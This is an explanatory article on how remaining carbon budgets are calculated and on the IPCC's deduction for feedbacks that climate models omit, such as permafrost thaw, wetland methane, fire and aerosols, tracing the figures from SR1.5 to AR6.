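# Deductions for missing Earth system feedbacks in remaining carbon budgets

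## What a remaining carbon budget is and how it is calculated

A remaining carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit, from a stated date, while keeping global warming below a stated limit with a stated likelihood. "Net" means emissions minus the CO2 people remove from the air. The best-known budgets are for the limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. Researchers use the budgets to judge whether climate policies are together enough to meet a limit, and to work out how soon global emissions would have to reach zero.

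The standard figures come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC put the budget for a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2) from the start of 2020, in the climate science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), published in 2021. The world was then emitting about 40 GtCO2 a year, according to *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers* (Rogelj, 2021), by one of the scientists who wrote the assessment.

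The 500 GtCO2 budget already includes a feedback deduction, an amount of CO2 that the IPCC subtracts to account for some Earth system feedbacks that the climate models behind the budget omit. These feedbacks are processes that warming changes and that in turn add to or reduce warming. The most important omitted feedback is the thaw of permafrost, ground that stays frozen from year to year and holds a large store of carbon. The deduction is the last term in the budget calculation, and its size and meaning depend on the terms before it.

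### Why total emissions set the warming

A carbon budget makes sense only because warming rises almost linearly with the total CO2 that people have emitted since industrialisation began. Each added tonne of CO2 traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas's heating effect grows with the logarithm of its concentration. On its own, this would make warming level off as emissions accumulate. But the ocean also becomes less able to absorb carbon and heat, so more of each new tonne stays in the air and less of the heat it traps reaches the deep ocean. These two effects nearly cancel, and the IPCC found that all the studies it assessed attribute the near-linear relationship to this. Plants and soils contribute little to the linearity, but disagreement about how much carbon they will absorb accounts for much of the uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes.

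The slope, which scientists call the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE), is the warming that each unit of emitted CO2 causes. The IPCC derived it from two quantities assessed in other parts of AR6. One is the warming when steadily rising CO2 has doubled, about 1.8°C. The other is the share of emitted CO2 that remains in the air, about 53%, which determines how much CO2 people would have to emit to double the concentration. The best estimate of TCRE is 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (PgC). One PgC equals 3.664 GtCO2, so this is 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2. The likely range, which has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, is 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2.

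Paris budgets are well within the range where warming rises linearly with cumulative CO2 emissions. People had emitted about 655 PgC by the end of 2019, and the IPCC has high confidence that the warming per unit of cumulative emissions (TCRE) stays constant up to at least 1,500 PgC. The timing of emissions also matters little, because the temperature response to a sudden release of 100 PgC takes about ten years. A tonne emitted in 2025 has much the same effect on peak warming as one emitted in 2040. Each temperature limit therefore corresponds to a finite total of CO2 emissions, and warming stops at that limit only if net CO2 emissions fall to zero.

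Methane has no such budget because it breaks down in the air within years, so the warming it causes depends on the current rate of emission rather than the total emitted. For CO2, the linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming is less certain when emissions are falling steeply, as they would be under a carbon budget. The IPCC expressed medium confidence in the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE) for that case, provided the calculation also accounts for delayed warming and slow feedbacks such as permafrost thaw.

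### The equation

In the years after the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 to 2014, researchers published widely differing budgets for what was nominally the same limit. They used different definitions, different measures of temperature and different assumptions about other gases. Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, split the calculation into separate terms so that readers could see where two estimates diverge. The IPCC had already applied a simpler version in its 2018 Special Report on 1.5°C (SR1.5), and it kept the same framework for AR6. In words, the equation is:

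Remaining carbon budget = (warming limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − feedback deduction

Every term inside the brackets is a temperature, and the result is the warming that CO2 may still cause. Dividing this warming by TCRE converts it to tonnes of CO2. The feedback deduction is already in tonnes, so it is subtracted after the division.

**Warming to date** is the human-caused rise in temperature from a pre-industrial baseline, usually 1850–1900, to a recent reference period. Scientists have to separate it from natural swings in temperature and measure it in the same way as the temperature limit. Rogelj and colleagues cite work in which the choice of temperature measure alone changed the budget by more than 400 GtCO2. AR6 puts human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C.

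**Non-CO2 warming** comes from methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols and other agents. The term covers only the change between the reference period and the time net CO2 emissions reach zero, because that is when the CO2 total stops growing. Part of this warming results from cleaner air, because sulphur pollution from burning fuel cools the planet and cutting it removes that cooling. To estimate the term, the IPCC ran a large collection of scenarios with deep emission cuts through an emulator, a simple climate model tuned to reproduce the findings of more complex ones. The result was about 0.1°C to 0.2°C. The lower end applies to the 1.5°C limit, because scenarios with less total warming generally have less non-CO2 warming too.

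**The zero emissions commitment** is the further warming or cooling from CO2 after net CO2 emissions reach zero. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2 from the air, which cools the surface, but the climate is also still catching up with the heat that earlier emissions trapped, which warms it. The IPCC's central estimate is zero, with a range of 0.19°C either way over the following half century, so the term adds uncertainty to the budget without changing its central value. Most of the models behind that estimate do not include permafrost.

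**The feedback deduction** covers the feedbacks missing from the models used to estimate TCRE and the zero emissions commitment. CO2 from thawing soil can be counted directly in tonnes. The effects of feedbacks that work through methane, fire or the reflectivity of the land surface must first be converted into an equivalent amount of CO2, which Rogelj and colleagues warn is not always straightforward. They rated scientific understanding of the deduction "very low", below that of every other term in the equation.

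### AR6's budget for 1.5°C, step by step

With AR6's central values, the calculation up to the last term looks like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Warming limit | 1.5°C |
| Minus warming to 2010–2019 | 1.07°C |
| Warming left | 0.43°C |
| Minus future non-CO2 warming | about 0.1°C |
| Minus zero emissions commitment | 0°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | about 0.33°C |
| Divided by TCRE (0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | about 730 GtCO2 |
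| Minus CO2 emitted from 2015 to 2019 | 210 GtCO2 |
| Budget from January 2020, before the feedback deduction | about 520 GtCO2 |

The division gives a budget from the start of 2015, the midpoint of the 2010–2019 reference decade. The 210 GtCO2 emitted between then and the end of 2019 is therefore subtracted to give the budget from the start of 2020. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) includes these emissions as a separate term in the equation.

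The published figure is 500 GtCO2. At AR6's rate, the feedback deduction accounts for only about 11 GtCO2 of the 20 GtCO2 gap, and the rest comes from rounding. The IPCC rounded its budgets to the nearest 50 GtCO2, and Lamboll and colleagues show an unrounded value of 494 GtCO2. Working backwards from 494 gives non-CO2 warming of about 0.11°C, rather than the table's rounded 0.1°C.

Every 0.1°C inside the brackets corresponds to about 220 GtCO2, so with non-CO2 warming of 0.2°C the same calculation would leave about 300 GtCO2 instead of the 520 GtCO2 in the table. A change of 0.01°C moves the budget by about 22 GtCO2, twice the feedback deduction.

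### Choices and estimates

Anyone who picks a carbon budget has to decide how much warming is acceptable and how large a risk of exceeding it to accept. Rogelj calls these the two normative choices, and no measurement can settle them. Scientists can then estimate TCRE, warming to date, the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks, though some conventions are still needed, such as which years count as pre-industrial and how many decades of feedback to include.

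Non-CO2 warming depends on both physics, which determines how strongly the climate responds to methane, and policy, which affects how much methane farms and gas wells emit. AR6's figure assumes that governments cut non-CO2 gases about as much as in deep-mitigation scenarios. To test how much this assumption matters, Lamboll and colleagues calculated the 1.5°C budget separately for each combination of economic model and societal storyline. Their results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2. Rogelj and Lamboll (2025) report in a conference abstract, *The carbon budget might be smaller than you think*, that without adequate methane cuts, the budgets compatible with the Paris limits are already used up. Quoting a carbon budget without its methane assumptions is therefore risky, though people often do it.

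### What a 50% or 67% likelihood means

The percentages attached to a budget mainly express uncertainty about TCRE, which has a single value that scientists do not know exactly. AR6 treats TCRE as a bell curve centred on 1.65°C per 1,000 PgC, with a standard deviation of 0.65°C. The 50% budget uses the middle of the curve, so if people emit exactly that much, warming is as likely to end above the limit as below it. Rogelj offers another reading, in which governments that plan for 500 GtCO2 have a one-in-two chance of having to tighten their policies later to keep within 1.5°C.

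For a 67% likelihood, the calculation needs a TCRE that the true value has only a one-in-three chance of exceeding. On AR6's curve that is about 1.94°C per 1,000 PgC, or 0.53°C per 1,000 GtCO2. Dividing the same 0.33°C by this steeper slope and taking off the 210 GtCO2 leaves a little over 410 GtCO2, against a published 400. The IPCC's budgets from January 2020, in GtCO2 and with the feedback deduction included, are:

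| Likelihood of staying below the limit | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 2°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

These likelihoods cover only part of the uncertainty in the budget. According to a note in the IPCC's summary for policymakers, they include uncertainty about TCRE and the additional feedbacks. They only partially include uncertainty about warming to date (±550 GtCO2) and the response to other gases (±220 GtCO2), and they exclude uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment (±420 GtCO2). The IPCC did not combine all the uncertainties into one probability because some depend on each other and some are really choices.

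Lamboll and colleagues included uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment in their likelihoods. They drew 10 million random combinations of TCRE, zero emissions commitment and feedback strength, and calculated the likelihoods from the resulting distribution of budgets. In their updated calculation for 1.5°C, ignoring uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment would raise the 66% budget by 102 GtCO2 and the 50% budget by only 4 GtCO2. AR6's likelihoods leave this uncertainty out, so a "67% budget" from AR6 probably gives somewhat less than a two-in-three chance of staying within the temperature limit.

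The chosen likelihood determines how cautious a carbon budget is. Raising it from 50% to 67% lowers the 1.5°C budget by 100 GtCO2, which provides a margin in case the true budget is smaller than the middle estimate. Rogelj and Forster (2019), in *A new approach for understanding the remaining carbon budget*, similarly advise anyone who wants protection against a later downward revision to aim for a smaller budget from the start. The central value of the feedback deduction in AR6 is a correction to the middle estimate for feedbacks that the models omit, so it applies even at a 50% likelihood.

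### Why the deduction covers only further warming

The deduction should not include warming that feedbacks missing from the models have already caused since 1850, because warming to date comes from observed temperature records. Permafrost, for example, has been thawing for decades, and any warming its carbon has caused so far is part of the 1.07°C. That warming has already reduced the budget by narrowing the gap between present warming and the limit, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

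The missing processes matter when TCRE is used to convert the remaining warming into tonnes of CO2. If the models behind TCRE contain no permafrost, they miss the carbon that thaw will add as the planet warms from 1.07°C to 1.5°C. AR6 therefore applies its deduction per degree of additional warming, and Lamboll and colleagues also multiply their feedback term by future warming only. Applying the rate to the full 1.5°C would make the deduction about three and a half times as large.

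This reasoning works best for feedbacks that respond quickly. Ground that has already warmed can keep releasing carbon for a long time, and the warming measured so far does not include the effect of those future emissions. A deduction that scales only with future warming can miss some of this delayed release.

Feedbacks can also be double counted if the models already include them. Rogelj and colleagues note that a feedback that grows in step with temperature could be included in TCRE instead of the deduction, provided it isn't counted in both. As modellers add permafrost and other processes to their models, what the deduction covers has to change too.

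## The feedbacks that climate models leave out

Permafrost thaw is the largest warming feedback behind the deduction. The soils and deeper deposits of the northern permafrost region hold an estimated 1,460 to 1,600 PgC, according to Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues in *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, the carbon-cycle chapter of AR6. That is about twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and more than twice what people had emitted by the end of 2019. Permafrost itself contains 1,070 to 1,360 PgC of this, and the rest is in unfrozen soils in the region. Other cold places matter much less. The Tibetan plateau, for example, stores about 3% as much carbon as the Arctic.

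Permafrost carbon comes from plants that took CO2 out of the air over thousands of years. Cold and waterlogging slowed the decay of their remains, which built up in the soil and froze. Only part of this carbon will reach the air in the coming decades, because much of the ground will stay frozen and thawed material takes time to decay. The feedback therefore depends much more on the rate of thaw and decay than on the total amount of carbon stored.

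### From thaw to CO2 and methane

The ground above the permafrost, called the active layer, thaws each summer and refreezes each winter. As the climate warms, this layer gets deeper and stays thawed for longer, so microbes can reach plant remains that had been frozen. In dry ground, where oxygen gets into the soil, microbes turn the carbon into CO2, while in waterlogged ground, which has little oxygen, other microbes turn some of it into methane. Decay is usually slower without oxygen, but a tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of CO2, so wet ground can add more warming than its carbon loss alone would suggest.

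Decaying soil releases nutrients, and plants that had been short of them grow faster and absorb more CO2, which takes back some of the carbon. Over longer periods, new peat and the sediment of lakes that form on thawed ground also store carbon. But more vegetation also has a warming effect, because shrubs that stick out above the snow darken the surface and make it absorb more sunlight.

Researchers can already detect the loss of old carbon. Carbon-14 is radioactive and decays over time, so carbon that has been in the ground for thousands of years contains little of it. Carbon-14 measurements show ancient carbon in the gases from thawing soils and in Arctic rivers. Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that some permafrost areas now emit more CO2 than they absorb. But no one has found a trend over several decades in CO2 or methane emissions from the permafrost region as a whole. There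 are too few monitoring sites to rule one out, and because plants absorb carbon in summer and the soil loses it in winter, it is hard to tell even whether the region gains or loses carbon over a year.

### Gradual thaw, abrupt thaw and fire

Gradual thaw is the slow deepening of the active layer and the lengthening of the thaw season. It affects large areas at a fairly even pace, so a model can approximate it from soil temperature, thaw depth and the amount of carbon at each depth.

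Abrupt thaw happens where the ground contains a lot of ice. When the ice melts, the ground collapses, which can expose deep carbon within years or decades. Hillsides slump, and melting ice wedges leave troughs. Water collects in the hollows and forms lakes, which warm the ground beneath them, expand and sometimes drain. These processes mostly occur where the soil is very rich in carbon. In the studies that Canadell and colleagues assessed, they contribute up to half of the net greenhouse gas release from permafrost loss.

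Fire can speed up both kinds of thaw. Moss and plant litter insulate frozen ground from summer heat, and a fire that burns them off lets the heat reach deeper. A model that counts only the carbon released by burning leaves out the emissions from the extra thaw in later years.

### Why most models lack permafrost carbon

Earth system models simulate the carbon cycle together with the atmosphere, ocean and land. Modelling centres run them through the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the IPCC uses the results. None of the models in the project's fifth round, which informed the IPCC's 2013 report, included permafrost carbon. In the sixth round, which informed AR6, two of the 11 models that Canadell and colleagues compared did. Both use the Community Land Model as their land component, so their estimates are not independent. They simulate how a deeper active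 layer affects decay, but none of the 11 simulates ground collapse or the interaction between fire and permafrost.

Leaving out permafrost carbon can make a model project a carbon gain where it would otherwise project a loss. On average, the sixth-round models show the permafrost region gaining carbon as the climate warms, because warmer conditions help northern plants grow and most of the models have no frozen carbon to lose. The models that include permafrost carbon show a loss. The IPCC therefore could not treat the omission as random error around a correct average.

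Part of the difficulty is scale. Global models usually divide the land into cells about 100 km across or larger, while a slumping hillside or thaw lake may be only a few hundred metres wide. A cell with one average temperature and one average soil can approximate a slowly deepening active layer, but it cannot show one ice-rich slope collapsing while the next stays in place.

Many land models also simulated only a few metres of soil and did not track how deep the carbon was, although about 70% of the carbon in permafrost lies below the first metre. A model that does not track depth cannot keep deep carbon frozen while carbon near the surface decays.

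The equations for soil carbon were also a poor fit for permafrost, because modellers had developed many of them for grasslands and temperate soils, where carbon does not stay frozen for thousands of years. Comparisons with real soils suggest that the models in both rounds underestimate how strongly decay at high latitudes responds to warming. Most sixth-round models also leave out peat, which can dry out and then decay or burn. Modellers have few measurements against which to test improvements, because the Arctic is large, varied and hard to monitor in winter.

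### AR6's estimate of permafrost emissions

Because so few Earth system models included permafrost carbon, the IPCC used published studies based on separate models that did. It calculated the carbon release by 2100 per degree of global warming across a wide range of emissions scenarios. The best estimate is 18 PgC of CO2 per degree, with a 5–95% range of 3.1 to 41 PgC. Methane adds the equivalent of 2.8 PgC per degree, with a range of 0.7 to 7.3 PgC.

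The two central values add up to about 21 PgC, or 77 GtCO2, per degree. For general readers, Canadell and colleagues give the range as 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree with methane included. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives almost exactly these figures. The central estimate equals about two years of human CO2 emissions at the 2019 rate per degree of warming.

Over the 0.43°C between warming in 2010–2019 and the 1.5°C limit, the central estimate of the permafrost effect is about 33 GtCO2, with a range of 6 to 75 GtCO2. AR6 deducts about 11 GtCO2 for all omitted feedbacks together, a third of that central estimate, because cooling feedbacks offset much of the permafrost effect.

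The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest, and differences in future emissions explain only some of this spread. One modelling study that Canadell and colleagues cite projected a release of 20 to 58 PgC of CO2 by 2100 in a scenario with strong emission cuts, and 28 to 92 PgC in one with moderate cuts. The two ranges overlap substantially, so uncertainty about how permafrost behaves matters more here than the choice between the scenarios. Models can differ in how much carbon they start with, how fast the ground thaws, how quickly the carbon decays and how much of it plants take back. For the centuries after 2100, results from a group of models run with moderate emissions ranged from a gain of 14 PgC in soil carbon to a loss of 54 PgC.

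A value per degree also assumes that the release grows in proportion to warming. Some studies support this, while others find that emissions grow faster or more slowly than warming. In one study of abrupt thaw, methane emissions over this century were 4,100 million tonnes with moderate warming and 5,300 million tonnes, only about 30% more, with high warming. The IPCC has low confidence in the size and timing of the feedback and in its proportionality to warming.

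Some permafrost scientists think the estimate is too low. Woodwell Climate, an American research centre, objects in its *Review of permafrost science in IPCC’s AR6 WG1* that the range of 3 to 41 PgC per degree assumes a linear response and excludes abrupt thaw and interactions with fire. The objection is mostly fair, and Canadell and colleagues give the incomplete treatment of abrupt thaw as a reason for low confidence. It does not apply to the whole assessment, however, because the methane estimate draws partly on studies that include abrupt thaw. Even a range that covers every published result can be too narrow or centred in the wrong place if the models behind it share an omission. The missing processes that Woodwell Climate lists would mostly add emissions.

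### Why AR6 found no runaway threshold

In the models that the IPCC assessed, emissions from thawing permafrost keep rising as the planet warms, possibly for hundreds of years. The models do not show the tipping point that many people fear, a single temperature above which thaw would cause enough warming to sustain itself and accelerate.

A rough calculation with AR6's numbers shows why the feedback amplifies warming without causing runaway warming. One degree of warming releases the equivalent of about 21 PgC by 2100. At a TCRE of 1.65°C per 1,000 PgC, that carbon causes about 0.035°C of further warming, which thaws more ground. Each round of warming is only 3.5% as large as the one before, so the total levels off at about 1.04°C. At the top of the range, about 48 PgC per degree, the ratio is 8% and the total is about 1.09°C.

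For warming to run away, each round of warming would have to be at least as large as the last. That would take a release of about 600 PgC per degree, which is more than 12 times the top of AR6's range and would use up the whole northern stock in less than three degrees of warming. Some models give a stronger feedback than this calculation does. In one that Canadell and colleagues cite, adding permafrost raised TCRE by about 15%, which is still far from a runaway. The calculation counts only emissions up to 2100, though, and thawed ground will keep releasing carbon after that.

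Permafrost can collapse suddenly in particular places even without a global threshold. Ice-rich hillsides and lake shores can give way at different temperatures, so many separate collapses across the Arctic can add up to what looks like a smooth increase. Recent model results suggest this pattern, although Canadell and colleagues still consider it unclear whether permafrost as a whole has one abrupt threshold.

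The term "tipping point" causes much of the confusion. In *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016) separate the moment a system becomes committed to a change from the time the change takes place. A small amount of warming can commit a slow system to a large change that takes centuries. They suggest keeping "tipping point" for cases with no significant delay between the two, since most people expect a tipping point to be quick. The distinction matters for permafrost because its carbon losses can be lasting without being sudden. Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that these losses are irreversible over a century or more.

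Evidence from the end of the last ice age also counts against a sudden burst of methane. Air trapped in Antarctic ice shows that old carbon stores, including permafrost, released little methane as the planet warmed, and that most of the rise in methane came from tropical wetlands and floodplains. Such evidence is weaker for CO2, so it cannot rule out large CO2 emissions from thawing permafrost. Methane hydrates, ice-like solids that hold methane mainly in ocean sediments, are very unlikely to add much warming in the next few centuries, because heat takes millennia to reach most of them.

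### Wetlands, fire and nitrous oxide

AR6 expresses the strength of each feedback as the extra heating it causes, in watts per square metre (W/m²), for every degree of warming. Negative values mean cooling. This scale makes it possible to compare feedbacks that work through different gases and particles:

| Feedback | Extra heating per °C of warming (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| CO2 from permafrost | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.20) |
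| Methane from permafrost | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.04) |
| Methane from wetlands | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| CO2 from fire | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Nitrous oxide from land | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Nitrous oxide from the ocean | −0.008 ± 0.002 |
| Aerosols and atmospheric chemistry | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.01) |

Wetlands across the world, including the tropics, produce methane in the same way as waterlogged tundra. Warmer soil speeds up decay, so emissions rise. Changes in rainfall also affect emissions by changing how much land is waterlogged. The models all project an increase in wetland methane this century, but the size of the increase varies between them.

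The table's wetland figure covers only the response to climate. Higher CO2 also makes plants grow faster, which gives the microbes more material to break down. Estimates that include this effect run from 0.01 to 0.16 W/m² per degree. They are hard to use in a deduction that scales with temperature, since part of the increase in methane comes from the CO2 and would happen without warming.

Hotter and drier weather adds CO2 to the atmosphere by making fires more frequent or severe in many regions, including boreal forests. Regrowth can reabsorb the carbon over the following decades, but not if fires return too soon or sparser vegetation replaces the forest. In the fifth-round models that included fire, projected carbon emissions from fire rose by 8% to 58%. The results differ partly because people start fires, put them out and change the land. Canadell and colleagues have medium confidence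 that fire amplifies warming, but very low confidence in the size of the effect.

The IPCC left the fire estimate out of its combined figure for CO2 feedbacks because there was too little evidence. Five of the 11 sixth-round models already simulate fire, so deducting a full allowance for it from the budget would count some of its effect twice. Without any allowance, the budget would leave out the effect that the other six models miss.

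The IPCC treats large-scale forest dieback as a possible abrupt change with a low probability this century. To find an upper limit for the Amazon, Canadell and colleagues assumed almost 4°C of tropical warming and no extra growth from higher CO2 concentrations, and estimated a release of less than 200 PgC over the century. They consider this case very unlikely, because most models show tropical forests continuing to gain carbon. Those models may underestimate the damage from drought and fire, but they may also underestimate how well diverse forests can adapt.

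Microbes in soil and seawater produce nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, as they process nitrogen. Warming speeds up this process on land, so emissions rise and add to the warming. Thawing permafrost also releases nitrous oxide, but the models behind the estimate leave out the large increases that may occur in boreal and Arctic soils.

In the ocean, by contrast, models project that nitrous oxide emissions will fall by 4% to 12% this century in a very high-emissions scenario, which would slightly reduce warming. A warmer surface mixes less with the deeper water that supplies nutrients, so marine life produces less organic matter for microbes to process. Nitrous oxide also escapes from the water more slowly as it builds up in the air. Over thousands of years, the ocean's loss of oxygen may reverse the decline in emissions.

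### Aerosols, dust, ozone and the lifetime of methane

The largest value in the table is a cooling effect from changes in aerosols (fine particles in the air) and in the chemical reactions that create and destroy greenhouse gases. Most aerosols reflect sunlight, and many also help form brighter clouds, so any increase in natural aerosols as the world warms would reduce that warming somewhat.

Trees emit carbon compounds, such as those behind the smell of pine, and generally emit more in warmer weather. These compounds react in the air to form particles that cool the surface. But the same reactions can also cause warming by producing ozone, a greenhouse gas, and using up the chemicals that break down methane.

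The ocean emits sea salt, which wind and breaking waves throw into the air, and dimethyl sulphide, a gas from plankton that turns into reflective particles. If warming increases these emissions, they have a cooling effect, but if plankton become less productive, dimethyl sulphide emissions can fall, which adds to the warming. The dust feedback is similarly uncertain, because dust emissions depend on wind, drought and plant cover, and dust particles absorb heat as well as reflecting sunlight. *Climate-driven chemistry and aerosol feedbacks in CMIP6 Earth system models* (Thornhill, Collins and colleagues, 2021) examined these natural emissions in the generation of models that informed AR6.

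Warmer air holds more water vapour, which speeds up the destruction of ozone in the lower atmosphere. Water vapour also helps to form hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that breaks down methane, so methane lasts for less time. Both changes reduce warming. Extra methane from wetlands and permafrost counteracts the second change by using up hydroxyl, which makes the remaining methane last longer.

The central estimate for aerosols and chemistry is about twice as large as the one for permafrost CO2, and in the opposite direction. It is very uncertain, with a range from strong cooling to almost no effect. AR6 counts the changes in ozone and methane lifetime as part of future non-CO2 warming, so only the remaining aerosol effects offset permafrost emissions in the feedback deduction.

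## The 2018 allowance of 100 GtCO2

The IPCC first quantified the missing feedbacks in SR1.5, its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The budgets in its previous major assessment, the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) of 2013 to 2014, made no explicit allowance for them. AR5 covered thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands, but researchers had not yet estimated how much most of these processes would reduce a budget. AR5's budget for 1.5°C, about 400 GtCO2 from the start of 2011, in effect had a feedback deduction of zero.

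AR5's method had no obvious step for a deduction because its budgets came directly from runs of 20 climate models. Scientists looked at cumulative CO2 emissions in each run when warming reached the limit, and the 400 GtCO2 budget was the total at which about two-thirds of the runs were still below 1.5°C. Warming to date, the effect of other gases and TCRE were all implicit in the runs. The budget therefore left out any process missing from the models, and the result did not show the omission.

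For SR1.5, Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with 1.5°C in the Context of Sustainable Development*, calculated the budget term by term instead. This raised the 1.5°C budget by about 300 GtCO2, mostly because they started from the warming observed by 2006–2015 rather than the past warming simulated by models. They listed the missing feedbacks separately and estimated that these would reduce the budget by about 100 GtCO2 by 2100. This deduction, the IPCC's first for feedbacks, offset about a third of the increase from the rest of the revision.

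### From heating to tonnes of CO2

The 100 GtCO2 allowance comes from Lowe and Bernie (2018), *The impact of Earth system feedbacks on carbon budgets and climate response*. They made a first estimate of the combined effect of processes that AR5 had described but budget calculations usually left out, such as carbon from thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands. Their median estimate reduced the budget by about 100 GtCO2 for the 1.5°C limit and about 150 GtCO2 for 2°C. The upper end of their range was about 350 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 500 GtCO2 for 2°C.

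The 100 GtCO2 figure required converting extra heating into tonnes of CO2. Rogelj and colleagues describe the method as a simple scaling of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. As a rough example of such a scaling, the planet loses about 1.2 W/m² more heat to space for each degree of warming, which eventually stops the warming. A feedback that adds 0.1 W/m² per degree reduces that loss to 1.1 W/m². The same amount of CO2 then causes about 9% more warming, so people can emit about 8% less of it for the same final temperature.

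This shortcut lets researchers combine many poorly understood processes without a detailed model of each. Its weakness is that thawed ground releases carbon over centuries, but the ratio of 1.2 to 1.1 includes no information about timing. In SR1.5, Rogelj and colleagues apply the result to "centennial time scales", which is about as precise as the method allows. They also note that Lowe and Bernie relied on an older understanding of the feedbacks, published by Arneth and colleagues in 2010.

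Lowe and Bernie's median estimate for 1.5°C is roughly 100 GtCO2, but their upper end is 350 GtCO2, and their median for 2°C is about 150 GtCO2. When Rogelj and colleagues discuss the estimate in SR1.5, they give only the figure of roughly 100 GtCO2, for both temperature limits.

### A climate model run from temperature to emissions

The most detailed check on the 100 GtCO2 came from Comyn-Platt, Hayman and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon budgets for 1.5 and 2 °C targets lowered by natural wetland*. They used JULES, a British land surface model, with 14 soil layers so that carbon could stay frozen at depth while the ground above it thawed. They linked it to IMOGEN, a simpler climate model that can imitate a range of full-scale ones.

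Climate models normally calculate temperature from emissions or concentrations of greenhouse gases. Comyn-Platt and colleagues instead prescribed three temperature paths to 2100: one that levels off at 1.5°C, one that levels off at 2°C, and one that peaks at 1.75°C before returning to 1.5°C. For each path, their model calculated how much heating was compatible with the temperature and how much CO2 the air could therefore contain. They then accounted for the carbon that land and ocean absorb to work out how much CO2 people could emit. The budget reduction was the difference between the results with and without the feedbacks.

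Without the feedbacks, people could emit about 830 to 1,060 GtCO2 between 2015 and 2100 on the 1.5°C paths. Permafrost and wetlands together reduced this by 91 to 139 GtCO2, or 9% to 15%. For 2°C the reduction was 122 to 189 GtCO2, or 6% to 10% of a much larger budget. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, where Comyn-Platt worked, gives a single value of about 116 GtCO2 for 1.5°C in its brief *Thawing permafrost and natural wetlands can make it more difficult to limit global warming*. Rogelj and colleagues cite the same value in SR1.5.

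Permafrost accounted for only 43 to 51 GtCO2 of the reduction and varied little between the three paths. Comyn-Platt and colleagues regarded this as an upper limit because they had chosen settings near the top of the plausible range, and they put the lower limit at about half as much. Most of the uncertainty came from wetlands, which reduced the budget by 44 to 139 GtCO2, depending on the temperature path and on how strongly methane production responds to warmer soil.

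Wetland methane reduces a CO2 budget indirectly. The extra methane warms the planet, so staying on a fixed temperature path requires less CO2 in the air. Plants then grow more slowly and the ocean takes up less carbon, so people have to cut their emissions by more than the drop in atmospheric CO2 alone would require.

The reduction for 2°C was larger than for 1.5°C, but by less than the extra warming would suggest. Warming from the present to 2°C was 83% greater than to 1.5°C, while the wetland effect was only 50% to 59% greater. For permafrost, this is partly because the calculation stops in 2100. By then, another 40 to 46 PgC of old carbon had thawed on the 1.5°C path and 62 to 72 PgC on the 2°C path, but only 20% to 30% of it had reached the atmosphere, so the deduction leaves out most of the thawed carbon. The rate of loss was still rising in 2100, even though the surface temperature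 had levelled off.

The model also omits the lakes that form when ice-rich ground collapses. As a rough test, Comyn-Platt and colleagues gradually doubled the wetland area in permafrost regions over the century. This reduced the budget by another 3 to 9 GtCO2, which they considered an overestimate because waterlogged soil also releases less CO2. But the test covers only the methane from wetter ground, not the deep carbon that a collapse exposes, so it is weak evidence for the effect of abrupt thaw as a whole.

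### A correction that left the 100 unchanged

In the original version from July 2018, Comyn-Platt and colleagues had put the reduction for 1.5°C much higher, at 47 to 56 PgC, or roughly 170 to 205 GtCO2. McSweeney reported these figures at the time in *Permafrost and wetland emissions could cut 1.5C carbon budget ‘by five years’* (2018), an article for the website Carbon Brief.

In October Comyn-Platt and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. Because of a coding error, the model had used wrong CO2 concentrations in some grid cells and so underestimated how much carbon plants and soils there would absorb. The error had inflated the wetland effect. Correcting it lowered the total reduction from 17–23% of the budget to 9–15%, and from the headline's "five years" of global emissions to about two to three.

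In a June 2018 draft of the SR1.5 chapter, Rogelj and colleagues cited a figure of 180 GtCO2 from the study. They changed this to 116 GtCO2 in the final text, but the allowance was 100 GtCO2 in both versions. Keeping the same allowance is defensible, since they offered it only as an order of magnitude. However, the match between 100 and 116 is weaker support than it looks, because they had considered 180 close enough as well.

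### The other studies behind the figure

SR1.5 lists three further estimates in support of the 100 GtCO2. Schädel and colleagues (2014) put an upper bound of 24.4 PgC, or 90 GtCO2, on carbon emissions from permafrost over forty years in a scenario with moderate emission cuts. Burke and colleagues (2017) used a single model and found that permafrost would emit 0.3 to 0.6 GtCO2 a year once warming had stabilised at 1.5°C, which would take about 20 GtCO2 off the budget by 2100. Mahowald and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of aerosols on ecosystems and found that ecosystems might release 0.5 to 1.5 GtCO2 a year if people stopped emitting aerosols.

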